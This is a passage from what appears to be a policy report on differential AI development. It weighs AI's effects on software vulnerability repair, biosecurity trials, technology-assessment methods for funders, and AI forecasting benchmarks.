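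Data from before Mythos Preview show some improvement. Customers of the security company Synack took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw in 2024 and 38 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). These customers pay for continuous security testing, so they are probably quicker than most. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, describes an IBM and Red Hat report that cites two other studies. In one, serious flaws in applications took about 55 days to fix, and in the other, half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days.

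Components take longer to fix because more has to happen after the maintainer releases a repair. Security databases have to list it, and each company has to work out which of its programs contain the component. Companies then test the new version, which typically takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages. Tuskira estimates that the whole process, from a private report to a repaired system in a business, takes three to five months.

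Attackers may not have to wait much longer than that for equally good tools. An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download and run, so the developer can't monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place. AISI found that two such models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The NCSC expects open models to reach skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027.

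Defenders might accomplish little in that time. If companies repaired a constant share of the remaining flaws in their components each day, and half were still open after 358 days, they would have repaired 21 percent after four months and 34 percent after seven. To repair 90 percent in seven months, they would have to repair the first half in about 64 days instead of 358. Developers can lengthen the head start by restricting access to their models, but only until an open model catches up.

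### Whether attacks have increased

Attackers have begun to make serious use of AI. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Comparing how many flaws attackers exploit each year is more useful than listing incidents, because a list doesn't show how many of the incidents would have happened without AI.

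Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Over the same eight months, the number of new flaws published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 to 10,740. Attackers exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws published in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

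The researchers suggest that most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public, perhaps because AI helps attackers work out how to exploit a flaw from its patch or announcement. In one case, an AI research agent discovered a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its publication. The agent was working for defenders, but attackers were able to use its discovery because the patch was installed too slowly.

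Other figures are more reassuring. VulnCheck confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws in its data. (VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws is much larger than Google's, so the two percentages aren't comparable.) The typical time between publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication dropped from about 29 percent to 23 percent. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity concludes that advanced models are for now more likely to help defenders.

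FIRST, an association of teams that respond to security incidents, expects about 66,000 published flaws in 2026. It says only a small and steady share need urgent action (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). Some of the increase comes from people cataloging old flaws. Even so, a steady share of a growing total means more urgent flaws, and teams have to sort through the rest to find them.

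### Attackers' phase or defenders' phase?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model places software by the share of its flaws that defenders have found, and the repair illustration adds the share of those flaws that they fix. Nobody can measure the first share directly, because the total number of flaws in a program is unknown. Researchers could estimate it with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake.

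Suppose two teams search the same program independently. Each finds 100 flaws, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 percent of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 20 percent of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 500. If 90 flaws were on both lists, the total would be only about 111, and the defenders would be close to finding them all. Garrity noticed that maintainers had patched 18 of Anthropic's published findings before Anthropic reported them, so searches do overlap, but estimating the total would also require the other searchers' full lists.

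Firefox offers rougher evidence. A better model found over ten times as many flaws in it as the previous model had two versions earlier, so the first search must have missed most of them. Even this carefully maintained browser was therefore far from saturation at the start of 2026. If the next few models find only a handful of old flaws in Firefox, the defensive phase has probably begun there.

The share of flaws fixed also varies, from 12 percent of those Anthropic reported to open-source projects to all 271 that Mozilla announced. In the repair illustration, the number of usable flaws never falls if defenders fix half or less of what they find. The 12 percent will rise as maintainers work through older reports, but at recent rates they would need to work between six and seven times faster just to stop the backlog from growing.

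The data suggest that different defenders are in different phases. Volunteer-run projects and organizations that install updates slowly appear to be in the phase that favors attackers, or will be once attackers have comparable tools. Companies that repair their own code quickly may already be leaving that phase. The low exploitation figures are inconclusive because they come from months when selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview and most attackers did not. VulnCheck's data also end in June, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

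These data support putting repair ahead of discovery, as CSET's simulation also suggested. Besides tools that test and install patches, a funder could pay for maintainers' time or for tools that trace which programs contain a faulty component.

Some useful measures don't depend on patches. The NCSC advises organizations to fix flaws within hours, but also to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, monitor for intruders and keep tested backups. It doesn't describe any of this advice as new. For example, a clinic that can't install an update this month may still be able to disconnect an old server right away.

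### What the novice biology trial found

For biology, the most informative experiment is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted a set of core laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could not. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of the group with AI and 6.6 percent of the group without it. If the groups were almost equal in size, that means four people with AI and five without.

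Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with the first result because people can do somewhat better on a typical task without completing all of them.

The interval makes a very large effect unlikely. If these models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the trial should have detected it. But the interval doesn't rule out a doubling, which would matter a great deal for a dangerous skill. It also doesn't rule out that AI made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed.

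The completion figures are even less precise because so few people finished. With four successes in one group and five in the other, a standard calculation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of their completion rates. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is too imprecise to rule out an effect on the few who might have succeeded anyway, who are the people a biosecurity official worries about.

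AISI found a much larger effect on planning. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as people using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Both findings can be right, because a beginner with an excellent plan can still fail at laboratory work, which depends on practice and on noticing when something has gone wrong.

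DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, makes the stronger claim that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of their reach. Supporting this claim requires a comparison with novices working without AI, which Hong and colleagues' trial included.

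The trial also can't show what later models can do. AISI's estimates for cyber tasks show how misleading an old result can be, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor solved it in every completed run. Progress in biology may be slower because models can't practice physical lab work. But they can get better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a description or photograph, which is the kind of help novices lack. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than arguing further about the old ones.

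The trial also did not test experts, so it cannot confirm or rule out that a model has reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology. It is more relevant to the "High" threshold, which concerns novices, although OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. The definition of "High" requires "meaningful" help but does not give a number, so people could accept the 1.4 estimate and still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

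### Protective uses of AI in biology

Other biological capabilities could protect people who never use them, and each has its own obstacle.

Outbreak detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak a week earlier means detecting it with about 70 percent fewer cases. False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose that 50 cities test their wastewater every week, that the test gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and that there is one real outbreak a year. The cities will have about 26 false alarms for each real one, and officials will soon stop acting on alarms. If AI cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent without missing the real outbreak, more than a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. (These numbers are invented.) A funder might therefore do more good by making alarms more reliable than by making them a day faster.

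A second use is screening DNA orders. Laboratories can buy DNA made to order, and many suppliers check each order against sequences from dangerous organisms. AI could help them recognize a dangerous sequence that isn't on any list. But a buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't check. If 19 out of 20 suppliers screened perfectly, they would stop 95 percent of buyers who chose a supplier at random, but none who kept trying until they found the twentieth. Attackers exploit the same kind of gap in software. Beyond a certain point, closing the gap takes a legal requirement to screen or free screening software for the last few suppliers, rather than a better model.

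Developers can also make the biological models themselves less dangerous, for instance by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that the filtering worked and was selective, but that people might be able to undo it with further training. AISI also examined whether coding agents can rebuild a biological tool from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool gains less time than it appears to.

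Vaccine design is the most familiar protective use, but a faster design doesn't necessarily mean faster protection. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within two days of the virus's genome being published, but American regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until December, after trials that took most of the year. If an AI system had produced the design in two hours, people would have had the vaccine perhaps two days earlier. AI could save far more time by predicting which designs will fail, helping to run trials, or preparing vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak starts.

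### Repairing software and protecting people

Software and medicine differ most after somebody has worked out what to do:

| Step | Flaw in widely used software | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Design the protection | Often days or weeks | Two days for Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine |
| Test it | Two to six weeks for ordinary packages | Months of trials with volunteers |
| Produce it | Copying costs almost nothing | Factories, materials and trained staff |
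| Deliver it | Users install an update | Clinics vaccinate people one at a time |
| Get people to accept it | Organizations fear disruption | People may fear the vaccine or not see the need |

A software repair can reach millions of computers overnight if they update automatically, but no amount of AI will get a vaccine to millions of people that quickly. So if the capabilities of attackers and defenders grow at the same rate in both fields, defenders will usually be exposed for longer in biology. This strengthens the earlier doubt about whether biology has a defensive phase. It is also a reason to be more cautious about speeding up a capability that helps both sides in biology than one that helps both sides in software.

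However, defenders against disease have the advantage that they don't always need to protect everyone. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune. An epidemic shrinks once each case leads to less than one more, so at least two-thirds of people must be immune. If a vaccine prevents infection and transmission in 90 percent of recipients, about 74 percent of the population would need to take it (two-thirds divided by 0.9). The remaining 26 percent would gain some protection from other people's immunity.

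A company that has patched 74 percent of its computers is in a worse position, because an intruder can look for an unpatched one. The advantage also disappears for biological threats that don't spread from person to person, such as toxins. Vaccinating three-quarters of a population takes time, so a grant for spare vaccine factories or better ventilation in public buildings, neither of which requires AI, might protect more people than a six-month lead in vaccine design.

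## When it is unclear whether a capability helps or harms

Vaccines are about as purely protective as a technology gets, but Nielsen points out that people could turn even these against others. A government might withhold a vaccine from a group it wants to harm, or immunize its own soldiers and then release the disease. He still thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall. Four of his other examples are harder, and informed people classify them in opposite ways:

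| Technology | Why it may be protective | Why it may be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that can strike back after an attack | They deter other countries from attacking first | They can devastate a country, and their owner might use them first |
| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | A country that feels safe behind it may be readier to attack, and its rivals may do something rash |
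| Brain-computer interfaces | They may help people keep up with advanced AI | Companies or governments could use them to influence what people think |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | It could limit climate change | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the harvests that depend on it |

Nielsen finds that many people deny there is any ambiguity but disagree about the answer. Some tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive.

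Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk includes two whose overall effect is unclear, superintelligence and surveillance. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would increase risk if it helped nanotechnological weapons more than the defenses against them. Yet he also finds it increasingly plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop enough protective technology. He disagrees with Bostrom more firmly about surveillance, which he expects to increase risk unless someone can design a provably beneficial form.

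Some of these disputes come from vague questions. In 2019 Bostrom advised against forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals drastically change the climate, but someone who accepts that advice could still support government research on geoengineering. The dispute over the missile shield would remain even if the question were precise, because two people can agree about what the shield does, who owns it and when it will be ready, and still disagree about how a rival will respond.

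### Why the sign is hard to determine

The *sign* of a capability's effect is positive if outsiders gain overall and negative if they lose. The sign can depend on who uses the capability. Safety researchers try to make AI models resist jailbreaks so that criminals can't get dangerous help from them. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay on what makes a technology defensive, imagines a dictator who installs AI monitors on his subjects' computers. If the subjects can't jailbreak the monitors, the same research helps keep him in power. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik worries that better forecasting could speed up an arms race if only one government had it.

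Whether a capability helps or harms can also depend on what arrives first. Voice cloning lets people who are losing their speech keep their own voice. But if it becomes cheap while banks still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity, thieves can use it to empty accounts. Much of that harm disappears if the banks have already switched to something safer. Tomasik applies similar reasoning to whole societies. He imagines technology advancing so fast in the Middle Ages that people came to the verge of general AI. Their institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed the wisdom gained over the centuries that followed. He would therefore judge AI-driven economic growth by how wise a society is when it reaches a given level of technology, not by how much wiser it gets each year.

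Later inventions can change whether a capability helps or harms. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that don't reflect radar. As Sandberg recounts, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in developing the stealth bomber. Similarly, an AI system that turns scattered papers into a clean database of protein measurements would help vaccine designers now, but somebody might later use the database to train a model that designs toxins. In the other direction, researchers can use convincing AI-generated videos to train software that detects fakes.

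People's reactions to a tool may matter more than its direct effects. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how well societies have managed new technologies, people drive more when cars use less fuel because driving becomes cheaper, and this can cancel up to a third of the savings. With AI, the reaction could outweigh the benefit. A government whose AI reliably blocked cyberattacks would be safer, but it might become more willing to launch its own, and a rival that expected this might strike before the system was finished. If a charity builds a carefully safeguarded AI laboratory assistant and shows that people will pay for it, investors may fund a company to build a cheaper one without the safeguards.

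People who agree about a capability's consequences may still disagree about whether those consequences are good. Nielsen recommends work on self-sustaining space colonies because they would be isolated from some of the destructive technologies on Earth. Tomasik, who mainly wants to reduce suffering, thinks that colonizing space would probably increase it massively. An AI system that designs better spacecraft would therefore be beneficial by Nielsen's standards and harmful by Tomasik's. *Beyond Defensive Technology* argues that defensive technologies in general preserve the status quo, so anyone who judges them also has to judge whether the status quo is worth preserving.

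Finally, early effects may not predict later ones. Manufacturers once replaced the ammonia in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which made the refrigerators safer for their owners. In the 1970s, Molina and Rowland discovered that chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer. Even a good study of kitchen accidents would not have revealed this. Similarly, a year-long trial could show that an AI tutor improves exam results, but not whether students who rely on it for ten years learn to study alone.

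### Collingridge's dilemma

By the time anyone knew that chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer, a whole industry depended on them. In *The social control of technology*, the British historian of science David Collingridge (1980) called this sort of problem the "dilemma of control". He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Once the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

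In 1908 engineers could still have changed the car's design easily, but they couldn't have predicted what millions of cars would do to city air. Haagen-Smit didn't trace the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust until the 1950s, after people had arranged their jobs and homes around driving. An AI company may face the same problem within a few years. Before it releases a model, the company can change almost anything about it but doesn't know how people will use it. By the time the company finds out, thousands of businesses have built products on the model and will resist losing it.

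Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than trying to get better at prediction. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people who cite the dilemma neglect this part of his work. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, proceed in small steps, and prefer technologies for which mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to fix. He was suspicious of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. Those features can make a successful technology cheaper to run, but they make mistakes much more expensive to fix.

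In the first version of their paper on differential technology development, Sandberg and his co-authors also argued that the strategy can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread, which partly eases the second half of the dilemma. Fossil fuels were entrenched long before solar power became cheap. Advocates of solar power didn't first have to persuade everyone to give up coal, because they could work on improving the alternative.

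### How well people have anticipated effects

Nielsen's main criticism rests on the first half of the dilemma. He accepts that people can often tell whether an existing technology reduces risk, as with flame-retardant building materials or aircraft safety engineering. But differential technology development is meant to guide investment in *new* technologies with broad, long-run effects. He doubts that the category is defined well enough to be useful for that purpose, and worries that funders who rely on it could create more problems than they solve. He says he has no strong conclusion, and recommends using the idea cautiously rather than dropping it.

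Sandbrink and colleagues agree that the strategy requires someone to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing. They conclude only that both are "sometimes viable", and the historical evidence is mixed.

Nielsen can point to his contested examples and to how much opinion about superintelligence has changed since 2002. Sandberg, who takes the other side, supplies two of the best failures himself. One is the Soviet censors' decision, and the other is Hiram Maxim's reply, when asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, that it would make war impossible.

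Sandberg also gives examples of successful anticipation. Physicists could tell before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Researchers are developing encryption that can withstand quantum computers before those computers are powerful enough to break today's codes. Sandberg expects anticipation to be easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens.

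People have mostly been better at predicting what a technology does than what others will do with it. Physicists foresaw the atomic bomb's power, but Nielsen lists whether a country's ability to strike back makes the world safer among the questions still in dispute. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore seem to be right about tools that do a narrow task and have direct effects, and Nielsen seems to be right about capabilities that mainly change how rivals, investors or whole societies behave.

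*Social Control of Technological Risks* reaches a similar conclusion from about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks. Societies did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists already know what a new factory's sulfur emissions will do, even if the process that produces them is hard to understand. Societies also did well when they could build caution into a small number of facilities. The article counts nuclear power as a success, although Collingridge considered it the clearest case of his dilemma and the article itself cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from radiation after the Chernobyl accident. It also includes some research risks that were handled well, such as those of early genetic engineering, which scientists paused to assess before they continued. The article concedes that in these cases people may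 simply have been lucky.

Societies did worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, such as ozone depletion, and with technologies whose risks depend on how people respond to them, such as smartphones. They also struggled with loosely defined fields that group technologies with different types of risk under one name, and the article puts AI in this group. Even so, people may be able to judge a narrow AI tool, such as an outbreak detector for city wastewater, fairly confidently.

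### Finding the assumption that changes the answer

Suppose a funder could speed up an AI system that forecasts political unrest a month ahead. Aid agencies could use the forecasts to move food and staff before violence begins, but secret police could use them to arrest the organizers of a peaceful protest. The funder can start by writing down its best guess for each important assumption, then changing them one at a time. The figures here are invented and give the net benefit to outsiders, in millions of dollars, after subtracting the project's cost.

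| Assumption | Best guess | Alternative | Net benefit under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | +10 |
| Accuracy | Right about 80% of the time | Right about 65% of the time | +4 |
| Counterfactual speed-up | Six months | Two months | +3 |
| Main users | Aid agencies | Secret police | −12 |

Only the last assumption, if changed, would turn the expected benefit into a harm. Another study of the system's accuracy would probably be easier to carry out, but it would only change the size of the benefit. The funder should also try changing two assumptions together, since this can turn the benefit into a harm even when changing either one alone does not.

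It may be easier to change the crucial assumption than to investigate it. If the funder can restrict the forecasts to aid agencies, it doesn't have to predict who else would want them. This won't work if the forecasts are useful only when the agencies publish them.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the funder thinks there is a 55 percent chance that aid agencies will be the main users and a 45 percent chance that secret police will. Going ahead is then worth 0.55 × $10 million − 0.45 × $12 million = $100,000, which is barely better than doing nothing.

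If the funder knew for certain who the users would be, it would go ahead only in the good case. That policy is worth 0.55 × $10 million = $5.5 million, so perfect information adds $5.4 million.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. The funder might spend a few months finding out who has bought similar systems and what they did with them. Suppose this inquiry gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the system is good or bad. There is a 44 percent chance that the system is good and the result is favorable (0.55 × 0.8), and a 9 percent chance that the system is bad but the result is still favorable (0.45 × 0.2). If the funder goes ahead only after a favorable result, its expected gain in millions of dollars is 0.44 × 10 − 0.09 × 12 = 3.32. The inquiry therefore adds about $3.2 million, and the funder shouldn't pay more than that for it.

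| How often the test is right | Value it adds (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 4.3 |
| 100% | 5.4 |

For a test that is right with probability *q*, the added value is 10.9*q* − 5.5. This is positive when *q* is above about 50.5 percent, so even a poor test can be worthwhile if it is inexpensive. Funders will usually have to guess *q*, but they can improve their guess by trying the test on older technologies with known effects. Nielsen recommends historical surveys of technologies with surprising consequences, which would provide cases to try it on.

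Testing takes time, and a late start may lose some of the benefit. Suppose testing uses up half of the speed-up, halving both the possible benefit and the possible harm. The funder can still expect about $1.7 million, compared with $100,000 for going ahead at once, so waiting costs very little when it is this uncertain whether the capability helps or harms.

The same 80 percent test is worth nothing if the funder already sees a 90 percent chance of the good outcome. Going ahead is then worth $7.8 million. An unfavorable test result would lower the chance of the good outcome to about 69 percent, but going ahead would still be the better choice, so neither result would change the decision. Some doubt about whether a capability helps or harms is therefore not enough to justify a study.

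### Preferring reversible steps

A funder can also learn by starting small. Suppose a pilot in one region has a tenth of the full effect, good or bad, and shows for certain which it is. If it goes well, the funder continues and gets the full benefit of $10 million. If it goes badly, the funder stops after a loss of $1.2 million. The expected value, in millions, is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 1.2, or nearly $5 million. That is higher than the expected value of the 80 percent inquiry, even though the pilot does some harm in the bad case.

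This works only if the funder really can stop. A company that runs a forecasting model on its own servers can cut off a customer or shut the service down. If it releases an open-weight model instead, secret police can keep their copy after the pilot ends. A published training method is just as hard to take back, even if the project that produced it was small.

Someone also has to notice the harm. Nielsen observes that markets correct dangers quickly when customers suffer them immediately and visibly. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year of service, other manufacturers soon learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets are much worse at correcting harms that are slow, hard to measure or spread over many people. An arrested protest organizer isn't a customer and may never learn that a forecast was involved. A pilot of the unrest system would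 therefore need someone to look for such cases and an advance agreement on how many would end the pilot.

### Using independent assessors

The people who want to build a capability are poor judges of whether it helps or harms, and so are experts whose careers depend on it. Collingridge thought that technical experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organizations that commission their work. One expert can also dominate a field. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe problem", which they name after the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. His findings came to determine a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong.

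Nielsen recommends regular, independent evaluations from diverse sources and wonders whether prediction markets could help. The unrest example shows how much extra assessors might add. If one assessor is right 80 percent of the time, hiring a second adds only about $16,000. When the two disagree, which happens 32 percent of the time, the funder knows no more than it did before either assessment. With a third assessor, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, which adds about $1 million to the value of the first assessment. The funder can save money by hiring the third only when the first two disagree.

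These figures assume that the assessors make mistakes independently. If all three rely on the developer's description of who will buy the system, they may all be wrong, and the second and third add nothing. It is better to choose people with different sources of information, for example an aid worker, a former intelligence analyst and someone who has organized protests under a repressive government. Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for never explaining how to decide which affected people should take part or how to give them real influence, and later work on responsible innovation hasn't solved this.

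Independent advice to one funder doesn't stop the many others from making mistakes, and a single mistaken funder may be enough to get a harmful capability developed.

### When no affordable test exists

Some tests cost more than they are worth. If an inquiry into the unrest system would cost $4 million and be right 80 percent of the time, the funder should skip it. A study can also be too imprecise to help, as the biology trial was. Its interval included both a doubling of novices' success and a reduction.

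The problem is worse for capabilities that might cause a catastrophe. Suppose the bad outcome in the unrest example were a loss of $1 billion instead of $12 million, with the same probabilities. A favorable result would justify going ahead only if the test were right at least 98.8 percent of the time. Few studies of a technology's social effects could come close to that. A test that is accurate enough for an ordinary product may therefore be useless for a capability that could help someone start a pandemic.

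For other questions, no test would give the answer in time, however much money was spent on it. A government can't find out how a rival will react to a new defensive system without letting the rival know about it. Damage to the ozone layer was detected only after decades of CFC production. Nielsen and Tomasik disagree about whether people should settle in space, and no experiment can resolve that. More evidence might narrow their disagreement about what would happen there, but they would still have to decide how much suffering matters compared with survival.

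A funder in this position usually has other options. Speeding up the unrest system is worth $100,000 on average, so any project with a reliable benefit of $1 million is worth ten times as much. When the dispute is about values, Tomasik suggests looking for work that people with very different goals would all welcome, such as better institutions for cooperation. The funder may also be able to support a narrower version of the system that clearly does more good than harm. For example, a system that forecasts food shortages would give aid agencies part of what they need and be much less useful for finding protesters.

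If a less careful company will soon build the unrest system anyway, the funder may do more good by paying for safeguards, or for a warning service that protest groups can use, than by just declining to fund the system. An AI company that has already built such a system can keep the model on its own servers until it has better evidence about who would use it.

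## What is known about AI as an adviser

A funder who wants a more certain benefit than the unrest system offers might consider AI that helps people make hard decisions, including decisions about AI itself. *Advisory use* here means using AI to inform decisions that affect large-scale risks, while people still make those decisions. It includes a minister asking an AI system how a rival would react to a missile shield, but not a system deciding by itself when to fire the interceptors.

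### The candidates

The philosopher William MacAskill lists five capabilities of this kind in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, and suggests calling them "artificial wisdom". They are forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, help with agreements and rapid education. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's list for Forethought is longer. It covers tools that improve people's judgment, tools that help them coordinate, and tools for specific risks. Some tools in the last group, such as better information security, protect people directly, but most of the rest would inform somebody's decision:

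| Capability | What it would do | Whose decisions it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Estimate which dangers and AI capabilities are coming, and when | Governments, AI companies and funders |
| Policy analysis | Find possible responses and estimate their effects | Ministers, regulators and legislators |
| Ethical deliberation and philosophy | Reason through new moral questions, or gather the preferences of many people | Legislators, voters and AI developers |
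| Help with agreements | Find deals that benefit every side, and check that the parties keep them | Negotiators for countries and AI companies |
| Rapid education | Explain new technology and events quickly | Officials and the public |
| Fact-checking | Rate how reliable a source is | Voters, journalists and officials |
| Safety research | Find and test ways to make AI systems safer | Developers deciding whether to train or release a model |

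MacAskill hopes AI will far surpass people in these fields, as it already does in chess and Go, before more general or more dangerous systems arrive. Unlike a game of chess, though, a policy often doesn't end with a clear result. The quality of the evidence on each capability depends largely on whether researchers have *ground truth*, an independent way to tell whether an answer was right. For forecasts, they can check whether the predicted event happened.

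### Forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates the others from data such as share prices. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, points out that models can't have seen the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

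The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.3², or 0.09, and someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

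AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters, and so was the accuracy of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked slightly ahead of the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often need judgment about one-off events.

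The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and the estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Until those results are in, it is reasonable to conclude that AI is about as good as the superforecasters, but not that it is better.

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, raised a different problem in *The Copier Line*. Entrants answering a market question receive the current market price, which already combines the judgment of many bettors. Dominus calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system may therefore score well on these questions mainly by recognizing when to use the market price as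 its forecast. An official who wants advice about a secret negotiation or an obscure virus usually has no market price to start from.

On September 5, 2026, an AI system also won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Hundreds of entrants had predicted things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

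The people who enter the contest aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and it covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI start-up, compares AI's wins in such contests to exhibition matches. He still concludes that AI is now nearly as good as skilled human forecasters, which he had denied a year before. One reason is that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. It read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

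The price of a forecast matters as much as its accuracy. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A city health department that cannot afford a panel of experts could ask an AI system a hundred questions in a morning.

### Harder questions about the future

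A government that is thinking of restricting an AI capability needs to know what would happen if it did. AI systems' success at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones like this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blogger's account of conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

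An accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government about the effect of a policy. Suppose that governments tend to restrict AI after a serious accident, and that countries with one accident are likely to have another. A good forecaster will then predict more accidents in countries with restrictions, even if the restrictions prevent some, but the government wants to know what the restrictions cause. An AI system can try to work this out by forecasting many combinations of circumstances separately, which would be far too tedious for people. At least one company does something similar, but Astral Codex Ten reports no known study of how well it works.

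Each year, the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, and this method may fail in a field that keeps speeding up. They may also have made one large mistake that affected many related questions. Either way, a funder can't assume that a system that predicts oil prices well can also predict when a dangerous capability will arrive.

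AI systems are too new for anyone to have tested their long-range forecasts. People's forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. In a 2015 study described by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead.

### Policy and crisis advice

A randomized trial measures a policy's effects, so trials can provide the ground truth that conditional forecasts lack. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomized, and asked them to predict the results. Vivalt used papers that came out after the models' training data ended, so that the models would not have seen the results. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Of these, 862 questions from 21 papers were recent enough to test the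 newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

Half of GPT-6 Astra's predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, or about 5 points on an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers would have given a typical error of about 8 points. Measured by squared error, which gives large errors more weight, the model did 39 percent better than guessing that average and 47 percent better than always predicting no effect.

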